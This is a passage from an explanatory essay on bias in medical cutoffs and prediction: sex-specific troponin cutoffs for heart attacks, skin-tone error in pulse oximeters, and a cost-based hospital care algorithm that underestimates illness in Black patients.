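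Shortage also changes the ethical argument, because giving a place to one patient denies it to another, and people can reasonably disagree about how to share places. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that in such cases an efficient policy may use a different cutoff for each group. They prove that several stricter definitions of fairness almost always lead to policies that everyone involved would want to replace, but they note that the same is not true of equal false alarm rates. Their case against equal error rates is therefore stronger for something like a blood test, which a health system could offer to everyone, than for something like a donated kidney.

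## Heart attack blood tests: one troponin cutoff for women and men

Emergency doctors who suspect a heart attack test the patient's blood for troponin, a protein that helps heart muscle contract. Damaged heart muscle releases troponin into the blood, where the level starts to rise two or three hours after the first symptoms, peaks after 12 to 24 hours and can stay high for weeks. Researchers can check a diabetes risk score against a blood test for diabetes, but doctors have no comparable check for the troponin test because it is part of the definition of a heart attack.

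Sepsis, kidney disease, heart failure and hard exercise also raise troponin, so a high level alone isn't enough to diagnose a heart attack. Mills, Newby and colleagues (2026) set out the current rules on behalf of four cardiology societies in *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*. A patient has an acute heart injury if the troponin level rises or falls between tests and at least one reading is above the cutoff. Doctors diagnose a heart attack only if there is also evidence that the heart muscle was short of blood, such as chest pain, changes on an electrocardiogram (ECG) or a blocked artery on a scan.

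### A cutoff taken from healthy people

Laboratories set the troponin cutoff at the 99th percentile of healthy people, the level that only 1% of them exceed. For most tests, researchers choose a cutoff by comparing the scores of sick and well people, but Mills and colleagues explain that this is impossible for troponin because no gold standard for diagnosing a heart attack leaves troponin out. The usual percentile for blood tests is the 97.5th, but cardiologists wanted fewer false alarms because many other conditions raise troponin. This method fixes the false alarm rate among healthy people at 1% but does not take the miss rate into account.

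Healthy women have less troponin in their blood than healthy men. The company Abbott tested 4,590 samples from healthy men and women with its high-sensitivity test, which can measure the tiny amounts present in most healthy people. The 99th percentile was 34 nanograms per liter (ng/l) for men, 16 for women and 26 for everyone together (Shah, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015, *High sensitivity cardiac troponin and the under-diagnosis of myocardial infarction in women*).

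A laboratory that uses 26 for everyone flags 1% of healthy people overall, but fewer than 1% of the women and more than 1% of the men. The exact rates depend on how troponin levels are distributed in each sex. If half the samples came from women, and the logarithm of the troponin level follows a bell curve of the same width in both sexes, Abbott's three figures imply that the cutoff of 26 flags about 0.4% of healthy women and 1.6% of healthy men. Separate cutoffs of 16 for women and 34 for men are each set to flag 1% of healthy people of that sex, whatever the shape of the distributions.

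If women having heart attacks also have lower troponin levels than men do, the pooled cutoff misses a larger share of the women. This resembles the hypothetical blood test that read 0.5 too low in one group, except that the troponin test isn't faulty, because women really do have less of the protein. Doctors noticed the difference only when the instruments improved.

### The Edinburgh cohort

In the late summer and autumn of 2012, Shah and colleagues studied 1,126 consecutive patients, 504 of them women, whose doctors at the Royal Infirmary of Edinburgh suspected a heart attack or a closely related emergency. The hospital's older troponin test was imprecise at low levels, so doctors used a cutoff of 50 ng/l for everyone. The researchers also ran Abbott's high-sensitivity test on the patients but did not show the doctors the results. Two cardiologists then reviewed the records and decided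 who had had a type 1 heart attack, the classic kind that usually starts with a clot in a heart artery. They repeated their diagnoses with each test and cutoff.

| Test and cutoff | Women diagnosed | Men diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| Older test, 50 ng/l for everyone | 55 (11%) | 117 (19%) |
| New test, 26 ng/l for everyone | 80 (16%) | 142 (23%) |
| New test, 16 for women and 34 for men | 111 (22%) | 131 (21%) |

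Diagnoses doubled in women, but the separate cutoffs account for only 31 of the 56 extra cases. The other 25 came from replacing the older test and its high cutoff. In men, the separate cutoff produced 11 fewer diagnoses than a cutoff of 26 would have. With a single cutoff, the new test left the gap between the sexes almost as wide as before, and separate cutoffs closed it. That doesn't prove the separate cutoffs are right, since heart attacks may not be equally common among women and men who come to an emergency department with chest pain.

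### A test that helps define the disease

The Edinburgh figures give two estimates of how many heart attacks the pooled cutoff misses in women, depending on which cutoffs define a heart attack.

| | Heart attack defined by 16 and 34 ng/l | Heart attack defined by 26 ng/l |
|---|---|---|
| Women missed by the single cutoff | 31 of 111 (28%) | 0 |
| Men wrongly diagnosed by the single cutoff | 11 | 0 |
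| Women wrongly diagnosed by separate cutoffs | 0 | 31 |
| Men missed by separate cutoffs | 0 | 11 of 142 (8%) |

The two columns describe the same 42 patients. Whichever cutoffs are used to define the diagnosis have a miss rate of zero, so a study that takes its diagnoses from one set of cutoffs will always make the other set look worse. Those 42 people are only 4% of the cohort, so the choice of cutoffs would barely change overall accuracy, even though it changes the number of women diagnosed by more than a quarter. That is a reason to be wary when *Sex Differences in Myocardial Injury*, a 2026 study that used a single cutoff with an older test, cites minimal impact on diagnostic accuracy as a justification.

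Avoiding this circularity takes evidence that doesn't depend on troponin. Shah and colleagues used an existing method that relies on an "umpire test", which is another sign of the disease, even an imperfect one. They compared 56 women identified as having a heart attack only by the new test with separate cutoffs, 55 identified by both tests, and 337 identified by neither. The signs included chest pain, ECG changes, age, kidney function and outcomes over the next year. On a combined measure, the 56 women closely resembled the 55. Within 12 months, 25% of the 56 had died or had another heart attack, compared with 24% of the 55 and 4% of the 337.

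This evidence is useful, but the numbers are small (14 deaths or heart attacks among the 56), and 25 of the 56 were above 26 ng/l, so a pooled cutoff on the new test would have identified them too. These outcomes are also not a fully independent check on the diagnosis, because old age and poor kidney function raise troponin in people who have had no heart attack, and they increase the risk of dying.

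An angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, is a better check on the diagnosis. *Why heart attacks in women are often missed in Canadian emergency rooms* (Favaro, 2026) describes Karen Humphrey, a 47-year-old from British Columbia whose doctors told her that her troponin was too low for a heart attack. She insisted on further tests, and an angiogram found a 90% blockage in one artery. But doctors order angiograms less often for women. In Edinburgh, among patients whom both tests identified, 47% of the women and 74% of the men had an angiogram. Only one of the 56 women whose results the doctors never saw had one. Without an angiogram, a reviewer has to rely more on troponin.

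### The Scottish hospital trial

High-STEACS, a trial of 48,282 patients at ten Scottish hospitals, introduced the new test and separate cutoffs into routine care. Each hospital began with its older test and a single cutoff of 40 or 50 ng/l, then switched to the new test with cutoffs of 16 ng/l for women and 34 ng/l for men. The researchers randomly chose which hospitals switched early and which late. Laboratories ran both tests on every patient throughout but gave doctors only one result, so the researchers could identify the same kinds of patients before and after the switch.

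The trial therefore evaluated a more sensitive test and separate cutoffs together. It did not compare separate cutoffs with a uniform cutoff of 26 on the same test, and the researchers used 26 only to group the women afterwards.

In *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Lee, Ferry and colleagues, 2019), a high-sensitivity test with separate cutoffs for women and men identified 1,771 patients with heart injury whom the older test had placed below its cutoff, and 83% of them were women. The number of women found to have heart injury rose by 42%, from 3,521 to 4,991, and the number of men by 6%, from 5,068 to 5,369. With the new test and cutoffs, 22% of the women and 21% of the men were found to have heart injury.

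A panel of doctors reviewed the records to decide what had caused each heart injury. Of the 1,270 newly identified women for whom the panel agreed on a diagnosis, 401 had had a type 1 heart attack. About 195 had had a type 2 heart attack, in which a different illness leaves the heart short of oxygen. The rest, about half of the women, had heart damage from other causes.

Separate cutoffs for women and men equalize false alarms among the healthy volunteers whose samples were used to set them, but in these hospitals they widened the gap. Among women without a heart attack of either type, 5.2% were above the older test's cutoff and 8.7% were above the new one. Among men, the figures were 4.7% and 5.3%. The women with heart injury were on average seven years older than the men, and troponin rises with age, which probably explains part of the difference. Most of the patients above the new cutoff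 without a heart attack did have heart damage, so their results were false alarms only for heart attack.

### Treatment and outcomes

Lee and colleagues compared how doctors treated patients with heart injury before and after the switch, and what happened to the patients over the following year.

| Patients with heart injury | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
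| Had an angiogram | 18% | 26% | 38% | 46% |
| Had a stent or bypass | 10% | 15% | 26% | 34% |
| Started two anti-clotting drugs | 22% | 26% | 36% | 43% |
| Started a statin | 11% | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Heart attack or cardiovascular death within a year | 18% | 17% | 18% | 15% |

After the switch, doctors treated more women and more men, and the increases were about the same size. The new test had reclassified very few men, so it can't explain most of the increase in men. Other causes, such as general changes in care over the years of the trial, probably explain some of the increase in women too. Women remained about half as likely as men to receive most of these treatments. Differences in the type of heart problem don't fully explain the gap, because even among patients whom the panel diagnosed with a type 1 heart attack, 53% of women and 73% of men had an angiogram after the switch.

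Heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths did not clearly fall. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and differences between hospitals, the rate among women with heart injury was 1.11 times as high after the switch as before it (plausible range 0.92 to 1.33). Among men with heart injury, it was 0.85 times as high (0.71 to 1.01).

However, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit for women. Newly identified women accounted for 195 of the 857 heart attacks and deaths among women with heart injury, and the older test had already identified the other women. If the new diagnoses had prevented a third of the events among newly identified women, the total for women would have fallen by less than 8%, which is within the range of the trial's results.

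### Are extra diagnoses worth having?

Skeptics can point out that a diagnosis is useful only if it leads to better outcomes. A person who has had a heart attack usually takes drugs for life, may become anxious or depressed, and may have trouble getting insurance or keeping a job that involves driving. About half the newly identified women had a kind of heart damage for which, according to Lee and colleagues, no randomized trial shows what treatment works. The 2024 review *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* describes a Swedish registry study of 12,489 patients in which separate cutoffs raised heart attack diagnoses by 11.5% in women and 9.8% in men. The adjusted rate of later cardiovascular events was 0.91 times as high with separate cutoffs, with a range from 0.80 to 1.03, which includes no difference. A higher cutoff for men can't by itself add diagnoses in men, so the Swedish results,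 like the Scottish ones, presumably also reflect a change of test.

Supporters reply that the newly identified women were clearly ill. In High-STEACS, about 13% of the women with levels between 16 and 26 ng/l on the new test had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease within a year. The figure was also about 13% among women above 26 whom the older test had missed, 19% among women whom the older test had detected, and 2% among women below 16. A single cutoff for both sexes would have put women with a 13% risk in the same category as women whose risk was mostly far lower. Supporters can add that a diagnosis improves outcomes only if doctors act on it, and many of these women never got the treatments that men with the same diagnosis received.

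The reply shows that the women between the two cutoffs were at risk, but not that treatment would lower that risk. The formula for the best screening cutoff depends on the benefit of treatment, which nobody has measured in these women. Lee and colleagues found that stents and bypasses were associated with a much smaller reduction in later events for women than for men. They caution that the comparison is unreliable because doctors choose whom to treat. If the difference is real, one possible reason is that women's heart attacks more often involve a torn artery or disease in the smallest vessels, which a stent may not fix.

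The strongest argument for a single cutoff in diabetes screening was that it treats patients with the same risk alike. That argument doesn't apply directly to troponin, because a troponin level is not a risk. In a study of 19,501 people cited in the 2024 review, women with a troponin T level of 10 ng/l had 9.7 times the risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death of women with almost no troponin. For men, the same comparison gave a ratio of 5.6. If women with almost no troponin have a lower risk than the equivalent men, a woman and a man at 10 ng/l could still have about the same absolute risk. The ratios alone therefore don't show that women need a lower cutoff.

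The same difficulty applies in reverse to men between 26 and 34 ng/l, who lose a diagnosis under separate cutoffs. Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that only 2.5% of men below 34 had later events, close to the 1.9% among women below 16. But the 2.5% is an average over 20,351 men, most of whom were probably far below the cutoff. As with lending, the useful comparison is between men just below 34 and women just above 16.

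### CODE-MI

Lee and colleagues named a Canadian trial, CODE-MI, as the direct test of separate cutoffs against a uniform one. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hs-cTn*, the trial planned to include 24,000 emergency patients with chest pain or breathlessness, excluding those whose ECG already showed the most obvious kind of heart attack. Hospitals start with the pooled cutoff for everyone, then switch in random order to a lower one for women. They use high-sensitivity tests in both phases, so the effect of the new cutoff won't be confused with that of a better test. Investigators will count deaths, heart attacks, hospital stays for heart failure and urgent procedures to reopen arteries over two years, along with the cost of tests and treatment.

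Of those outcomes, only heart attacks depend on where the troponin cutoff is, so the trial can use the others to avoid the circular definition. The trial started in February 2020. Its registry record, as copied in AI Analytics' *Hs-cTn*, lists it as active but no longer recruiting, with a completion date of March 31, 2025. The investigators do not appear to have published results. A Danish trial is also testing separate cutoffs, with 7,500 patients planned at 22 sites, according to FindATrial's *Evaluating sex-specific troponin levels for diagnosing heart attacks*.

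### The 2026 definition

The cardiology societies' 2018 definition recommended separate cutoffs for women and men with high-sensitivity tests, but many hospitals kept a single one. Without waiting for these trials, the societies have now made the 99th percentile for the patient's own sex part of the definition of heart injury, in a version the European Society of Cardiology announced on August 28 (ESC 2026). Mills and colleagues say this is necessary to avoid a systematic bias that leaves heart injury in women under-recognized. They also say research is still needed on how separate cutoffs affect investigation, treatment and outcomes.

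They reason that if heart injury is defined as a troponin level that only 1% of healthy people exceed, a cutoff that 0.4% of healthy women and 1.6% of healthy men exceed applies two different standards. This is a sound argument for using the same percentile for both sexes, but the 1% figure is a convention with no direct connection to the level at which treatment begins to help.

The definition doesn't govern every troponin decision. Many emergency departments use rapid protocols in which doctors repeat the test after an hour or two, send patients home if the level is very low and admit them if it is high. Mills and colleagues note that these protocols use the same cutoffs for women and men because they are meant to sort patients by risk, not to make the final diagnosis. A doctor may therefore use one cutoff to decide whether to admit a woman and another to diagnose a heart attack.

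Troponin levels also vary with age, and Mills and colleagues consider those differences just as important as the differences by sex. Among patients with a possible heart attack, about one in three over 75 has a raised level, compared with one in 20 under 50. Some of that gap exists because heart attacks and other heart conditions are more common in old age, but healthy people's levels rise with age too. No manufacturer has asked regulators to approve cutoffs by age, partly because studies of healthy people have included too few very young and very old people to set them reliably. For now, a hospital that follows the 2026 definition will use the same cutoff for a woman of 35 and a woman of 85.

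## Pulse oximeters: a small reading error near the alarm level

Pulse oximeters, the clips that estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a fingertip, can give different readings for two people with the same blood oxygen. Doctors can confirm the error by measuring the oxygen in blood drawn from an artery with a laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter. A good troponin test, by contrast, correctly gives lower readings for women than for men because women's blood contains less troponin.

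Both devices report oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen in the blood) that has oxygen attached. Low saturation is dangerous, so a reading that is too high can cause a miss, and a reading that is too low can cause a false alarm.

Doctors seldom check an oximeter against arterial blood, because the needle is often painful and a sample describes only one moment. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 study in which only 1.1% of emergency patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had an arterial test.

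### Two colors of light

Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more red light than hemoglobin with oxygen, while the two absorb more similar amounts of infrared. The clip shines both colors into the finger, typically at wavelengths of about 660 and 940 nanometers (nm), and a sensor measures how much light comes out. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so the light dips with every pulse. For each color, the device divides the size of the dip by the average amount of light, and then it compares the two colors:

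R = (red dip / red average) / (infrared dip / infrared average)

Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, give the second step, which converts R to a saturation:

saturation = C1 − C2 × R

Manufacturers find the constants C1 and C2 by comparing R with arterial blood samples from volunteers. If the constants were 110 and 25, for example, an R of 0.76 would give a saturation of 91%, and an R of 0.70 would give 92.5%.

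Melanin, the pigment in skin, raises an oximeter's reading because the device's light-emitting diodes (LEDs) each emit a band of wavelengths. If each emitted a single wavelength, skin color would make no difference, because skin doesn't pulse and would dim the dip and the average in the same proportion, leaving their ratio unchanged. But melanin absorbs more of the shorter wavelengths in the band, so the red light that gets through is slightly longer in wavelength on average. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less of this light, so R falls and the reading rises. The error grows as saturation drops, because more of the hemoglobin is then without oxygen.

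In *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (2025), Pologe, You and colleagues imitated the effect of skin pigment with nail polish. They pumped human blood through artificial fingers and put a glass slide between the oximeter's sensor and the finger. A coat of polish on the slide shifted the red light by about 7 nm, and a commercial oximeter then read too high at low saturations. Putcha and colleagues used Hampshire pigs, which have both pigmented and unpigmented patches of skin. In pigmented skin, the red signal changed less as the pig's oxygen changed. Both kinds of skin share one circulation and one state of health, so the difference can't come from illness or medical care.

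According to Benner and colleagues, about 85% of the volunteers in a typical calibration have light skin, so the constants that convert R to saturation are most accurate for people with light skin.

### A point and a half near the cutoff

During the covid-19 pandemic, England's National Health Service gave patients oximeters to use at home. It told them to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below and to go to an emergency department at 92% or below. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 91%, the alarm is set at 94% or below, and the device's random errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the device reads 1 point high on average, the patient's readings center on 92%, one standard deviation below the cutoff, and the device misses 16% of such patients. If it reads 2.5 points high, the readings center on 93.5% and it misses 40%.

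The same two devices would do this at other saturations:

| True saturation | Reads 1 point high | Reads 2.5 points high |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | misses almost none | misses 0.1% |
| 88% | misses 0.6% | misses 4% |
| 91% | misses 16% | misses 40% |
| 92% | misses 31% | misses 60% |
| 96% | false alarms in 7% | false alarms in 1% |

The extra 1.5 points matter only for patients whose readings were close to the cutoff. Among 1,000 patients at 85%, the second device would miss less than one more patient than the first, but among 1,000 at 91% it would miss about 240 more. Hospital staff who mostly treat patients with very low oxygen might never notice the fault, while staff monitoring mildly ill people at home would encounter it often.

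Saturations just below the cutoff are common even in intensive care. In the largest recent English study, 891 of 5,656 arterial measurements were 92% or lower, and 796 of those were between 88% and 92%.

### The 2020 hospital finding

Researchers have reported since at least 1987 that pigment can affect pulse oximeters, but few doctors paid attention until Sjoding and colleagues published *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* in 2020. Among American hospital patients whose oximeters read between 92% and 96%, the study found arterial saturation below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the White patients, as reported in *The Silent Saboteur* (Marrone, Cafaro and Klein, 2025). Doctors call low saturation that the oximeter misses hidden, or occult, hypoxemia. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a safety warning in February 2021.

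These figures are the share of patients with reassuring readings who had low oxygen, not miss rates, so they depend on how common low oxygen is in each group. If more of the Black patients were severely ill, the gap would be wider than the oximeter's error alone would make it. Race is also a rough substitute for skin tone, which varies widely among people of the same race.

### EXAKT

The English study EXAKT avoided both problems. It tested five models of fingertip oximeter from the NHS home scheme on 903 patients in 24 intensive care units (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*). The patients were on ventilators and already had a tube in an artery, so nurses and doctors could take a blood sample immediately after each oximeter reading, which gave 11,018 paired readings. The researchers measured skin tone on the back of the hand with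 a spectrophotometer, which records reflected light, and deliberately recruited more patients with darker skin. Nobody used the study oximeters to make decisions about care.

At any given true saturation, the devices read on average 0.6 to 1.5 points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin. The researchers counted how often each model read above 94% when the arterial saturation was 92% or lower. This miss rate ranged from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin and from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin. Within each model, the rate for dark skin was 2.3 to 7.1 times the rate for light skin. False alarms became less common as skin got darker.

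Martin and colleagues adjusted for the true saturation and found that patients with the same blood oxygen had different chances of setting off the alarm. A real difference in risk therefore does not explain this gap, although it did explain the gap in false alarms in the diabetes survey.

The choice of device mattered at least as much as skin tone. The worst model missed light-skinned patients more often (26.9%) than the best model missed dark-skinned patients (7.6%). Models that tended to read low missed fewer people but raised more false alarms, so part of the difference between models comes from where their effective cutoffs lie.

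The patients in EXAKT were critically ill people, who often have poor circulation in their fingers. Poor circulation makes the skin tone error worse, so the gap may be smaller in people at home. The researchers did not test the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use. An earlier study of 394 hospital patients found larger errors in darker skin and another of 400 found no effect, but both judged skin tone subjectively.

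### Why the standard accuracy measure missed it

Manufacturers report accuracy with a single number, the accuracy root mean square or A_RMS. It combines the average error (bias) and the random error (SD):

A_RMS = √(bias² + SD²)

A_RMS squares each error, so reading low counts the same as reading high. Suppose a device reads 0.75 points low in light skin and 0.75 points high in dark skin, with a standard deviation of 2 in both. Its A_RMS is 2.14 in each group, within the 3% limit that the FDA recommends. Yet with the alarm at 94%, the device misses 3% of light-skinned patients whose true saturation is 91%, and 13% of dark-skinned patients with the same saturation.

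In EXAKT, too, all five oximeter models read too low at high saturations and too high at low ones. Darker skin raised the readings throughout, which made them more accurate in patients with plenty of oxygen and less accurate in patients without enough. Random error was much larger than the skin tone effect and made up most of the total error, and Martin and colleagues found no consistent pattern in A_RMS across skin tones. They reject the simple claim that oximeters work worse in dark skin, since the effect on accuracy depends on the patient's oxygen level. But darker skin makes the readings less accurate in the patients the alarm is meant to detect.

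### Treatment, and the tools that take the reading as an input

Marrone and colleagues note that a hospital may send home a patient whose reading is 92% when the true level is low enough to justify admission. Fawzy and colleagues (2022) linked the discrepancy to delays in identifying patients with covid-19 who were eligible for treatment. Pologe and colleagues cite this and three other studies as evidence that high readings led doctors to give darker-skinned patients too little oxygen. They also describe a study of more than 87,000 patients in which Black patients had more hidden hypoxemia than White patients and were more likely to die in hospital.

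The link to deaths is the weakest part of this evidence. The 87,000-patient study analyzed existing records, and Black and White patients may have differed in how ill they were or in the care they received. Missing low oxygen very likely does some harm, but we can't determine from these records how many of the deaths resulted from a wrong reading.

The error also affects other tools that use the reading. Putcha and colleagues list several. A common protocol for sorting emergency patients requires an oximeter reading for everybody with breathing trouble. Researchers validated the Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index, which helps doctors decide how dangerous a blood clot in the lungs is, with arterial saturations, but popular online calculators let users enter an oximeter reading instead. Medicare, the American insurance program for older people, pays for home oxygen when saturation is below 88%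 and accepts an oximeter reading as evidence. With the two invented devices, a patient whose true level is 87% would qualify on a single reading 50% of the time if the device was the one that reads 1 point high, and 23% of the time if it was the one that reads 2.5 points high.

A risk model that uses these readings will usually carry over their error. If the same reading corresponds to lower true oxygen in dark-skinned patients, and the model treats equal readings alike, it will tend to underestimate their risk. A developer could correct for this by comparing predictions with outcomes in each group, but only if those outcomes don't also depend on the oximeter. For example, a model that predicts which patients will start oxygen would learn from decisions doctors made using the same faulty readings.

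Sleep clinics have a similar problem, because they often count a pause or drop in breathing only if the oximeter shows a large enough fall in saturation. Investigators at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, compared this method with the airflow record and found that the oxygen criterion picked up about 20% fewer of the breathing events in Black participants than in White ones, according to *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026). An error that grows as saturation drops could explain this, because it would make falls look smaller, and it fits the pig experiment. A constant error would not explain it, because adding 1.5 points to every reading leaves the size of a fall unchanged. The groups might also differ in how far their oxygen really falls during an event.

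### Skin-specific cutoffs

On paper, the simplest remedy is to raise the alarm cutoff. In the worked example, a cutoff of 95.5% for patients whose device reads 2.5 points high would bring their miss rate at a true level of 91% back to 16% and their false alarm rate at 96% back to 7%. Raising the cutoff to 95.5% for everyone would also work for dark-skinned patients, but it would cause false alarms for 23% of light-skinned patients at a true level of 96%.

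Real oximeters are harder to correct because the right correction depends on the model, the patient's skin tone and the saturation itself, which is what the doctor is trying to find out. For this reason, Martin and colleagues concluded that they could not write a single clinical rule. To correct for skin tone, the clinic would also have to measure it, ideally where the light enters the finger. Pologe and colleagues point out that in dark-skinned people the finger is often much darker behind the cuticle than in front of it, so moving the clip slightly can change the reading.

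Darker skin also makes readings noisier, and changing the cutoff doesn't reduce that noise. Benner and colleagues used pooled estimates from other studies, in which oximeters read 1.16 points high in Black patients and 0.44 points high in White patients, with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve, they calculated that among patients with a reading of 94%, the true level is below 88% in 14% of Black patients and 7% of White patients. If Black patients had the same average error as White patients but kept the extra noise, their figure would fall only to about 11%. The EXAKT results are consistent with this, since the AUC for detecting low oxygen tended to fall as skin got darker.

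For now, doctors can pay more attention to symptoms and to changes over time than to a single reading, as Martin and colleagues advise, particularly in patients with darker skin. Following the changes cancels out a constant error, but not one that grows as the patient gets worse.

### Different light

Replacing the LEDs with lasers would address the cause. The red laser that Pologe and colleagues used emits a band less than 1 nm wide, so melanin dims it without shifting its wavelength. They tested a prototype on nine volunteers with dark skin and nine with light skin, taking arterial blood samples as the volunteers breathed air with less and less oxygen.

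| Average error, in points | Dark skin | Light skin |
|---|---|---|
| Laser prototype | +0.26 | −0.01 |
| Masimo Rad-97 (LED) | +3.07 | +2.27 |
| Medtronic PM1000N (LED) | +3.25 | +1.03 |

The laser nearly eliminated the gap and was more accurate for both groups. But the study had only 18 volunteers, all healthy, and four of the five authors worked for Zynex, the company that owns the prototype. The FDA had not approved the device for clinical use when they published.

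Benner and colleagues estimate that single-wavelength light would cut hidden hypoxemia by 83% in Black patients and 65% in White patients. I would not rely on those numbers, because they come from drawing a straight line through the averages for two groups and extending it to a person with no melanin. The predicted direction of the change is more convincing than its size. Single-wavelength light also has a clear advantage over recalibrating existing devices, because constants fitted mostly to dark-skinned volunteers would make oximeters read too low in light-skinned patients and cause more false alarms. Lasers would need safety checks, since a narrow beam can heat the skin.

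Manufacturers are also working on software. Medtronic has FDA clearance for a new signal processor, which it promotes as more consistent across skin tones.

### Tighter standards, and the FDA's draft

The international standard determines which pulse oximeters reach patients, but the current version requires readings from only ten people, with A_RMS as the only measure of accuracy. Martin and colleagues say that it has no requirement on skin tone, while Pologe and colleagues say that at least two of the ten must have dark skin. Even with that requirement, two people would be far too few to detect a gap of about a point. A 2025 draft revision would require at least 24 volunteers, with six from the lightest skin categories and six from the darkest.

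In January 2025, the FDA proposed a much larger test in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, with at least 150 healthy volunteers and 3,000 paired readings, and at least a quarter of the volunteers in each of three bands of skin tone. The overall A_RMS should be below 3%. Average error should differ between skin tones by less than 1.5 points at saturations above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points at saturations between 70% and 85%. MedTech Dive reported that the agency also wants a prominent label on devices that perform comparably across skin tones.

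Martin and colleagues object that the 1.5-point limit is too loose, because in EXAKT they saw gaps of 0.6 to 1.5 points alongside miss rates more than twice as high in dark skin on every model. In the worked example, a gap of 1.5 points raised the miss rate from 16% to 40%. In the FDA's favor, manufacturers would have to show statistically that the gap is below the limit, so a device with a true gap just under 1.5 would probably fail. Showing that a device meets a tighter limit would also take more volunteers, and the problem would remain, since even a half-point gap would raise the miss rate in the example from 16% to 23%. Still, a standard that tested miss rates at the saturations where doctors act would measure what matters to patients more directly than a limit on average error.

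Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarizes an article by Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and colleagues, who welcome the draft as a great step forward but warn that it could cause unintended harm unless it is refined.

Manufacturers still advertise the old measure, A_RMS. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports an A_RMS of 1.6% across diverse skin tones for a newly cleared sensor. That is a good overall figure, but it doesn't show how large a gap remains between light and dark skin.

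The FDA's guidance is still a draft, and even a final version would be a recommendation, not a legal requirement. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed oximeter guidance as "under construction," outside both of its priority lists. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version is now a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, which means the agency intends to publish it if resources permit. The 2013 guidance remains in place until the final version is published.

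## A hospital care programme: predicting cost instead of illness

An oximeter's misreadings enter a risk model through its inputs. Errors can also enter through the label, the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict and then test it against. If the label understates illness in one group, the model can predict the label almost perfectly and still underestimate how ill that group is.

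The best-known case is an algorithm that American hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra help from nurses and more appointments with primary care doctors. The programmes are expensive, so places are limited. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

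Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used commercial algorithm. They had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later records, a level of access outsiders rarely get. The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and past costs, but not race. Its score predicts how much the patient's care will cost the following year.

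### Sicker patients at the same score

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, and their laboratory tests showed more severe diabetes and anemia, worse kidney function and higher cholesterol.

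The gap arose because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on White patients who were equally ill. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Black patients did cost more on average overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540), but that was only 12% more money for 58% more chronic illnesses. They also had nearly twice as many emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits, as one would expect if they had trouble getting routine care. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, but they can't tell from their data how much each contributed.

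To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it, until patients of both races at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A real programme probably would not reach 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows at the time of enrollment. It also added only Black patients, although some White patients below the cutoff were presumably sicker than some patients above it.

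### Why an audit would have passed it

A hospital could have checked the algorithm in several reasonable ways and found nothing wrong. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 18% of those above the cutoff, so they seemed to be getting more than their share of places. The algorithm didn't use race. And its scores were calibrated for the outcome they were meant to predict:

| | Black patients | White patients |
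|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the next year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The first two rows compare the scores with the label, and most auditors would not worry about the small differences. The third row compares the scores with illness. If one group costs less at the same level of illness, a score that predicts cost equally well for both groups has to underestimate illness in the lower-cost group, so a more accurate cost model would not have helped.

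In the diabetes survey, a correct score produced unequal error rates, and calibration was the evidence that the score was correct. That evidence is only as reliable as the label, which in the survey came partly from blood tests. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, oppose equalizing error rates, but they consider the cost algorithm defective because it diverted help from Black patients with great needs to healthier White patients.

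### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, all in the same way and without race as an input. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic illnesses that would flare up. They tested each model on patients it had not been trained on. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

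| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
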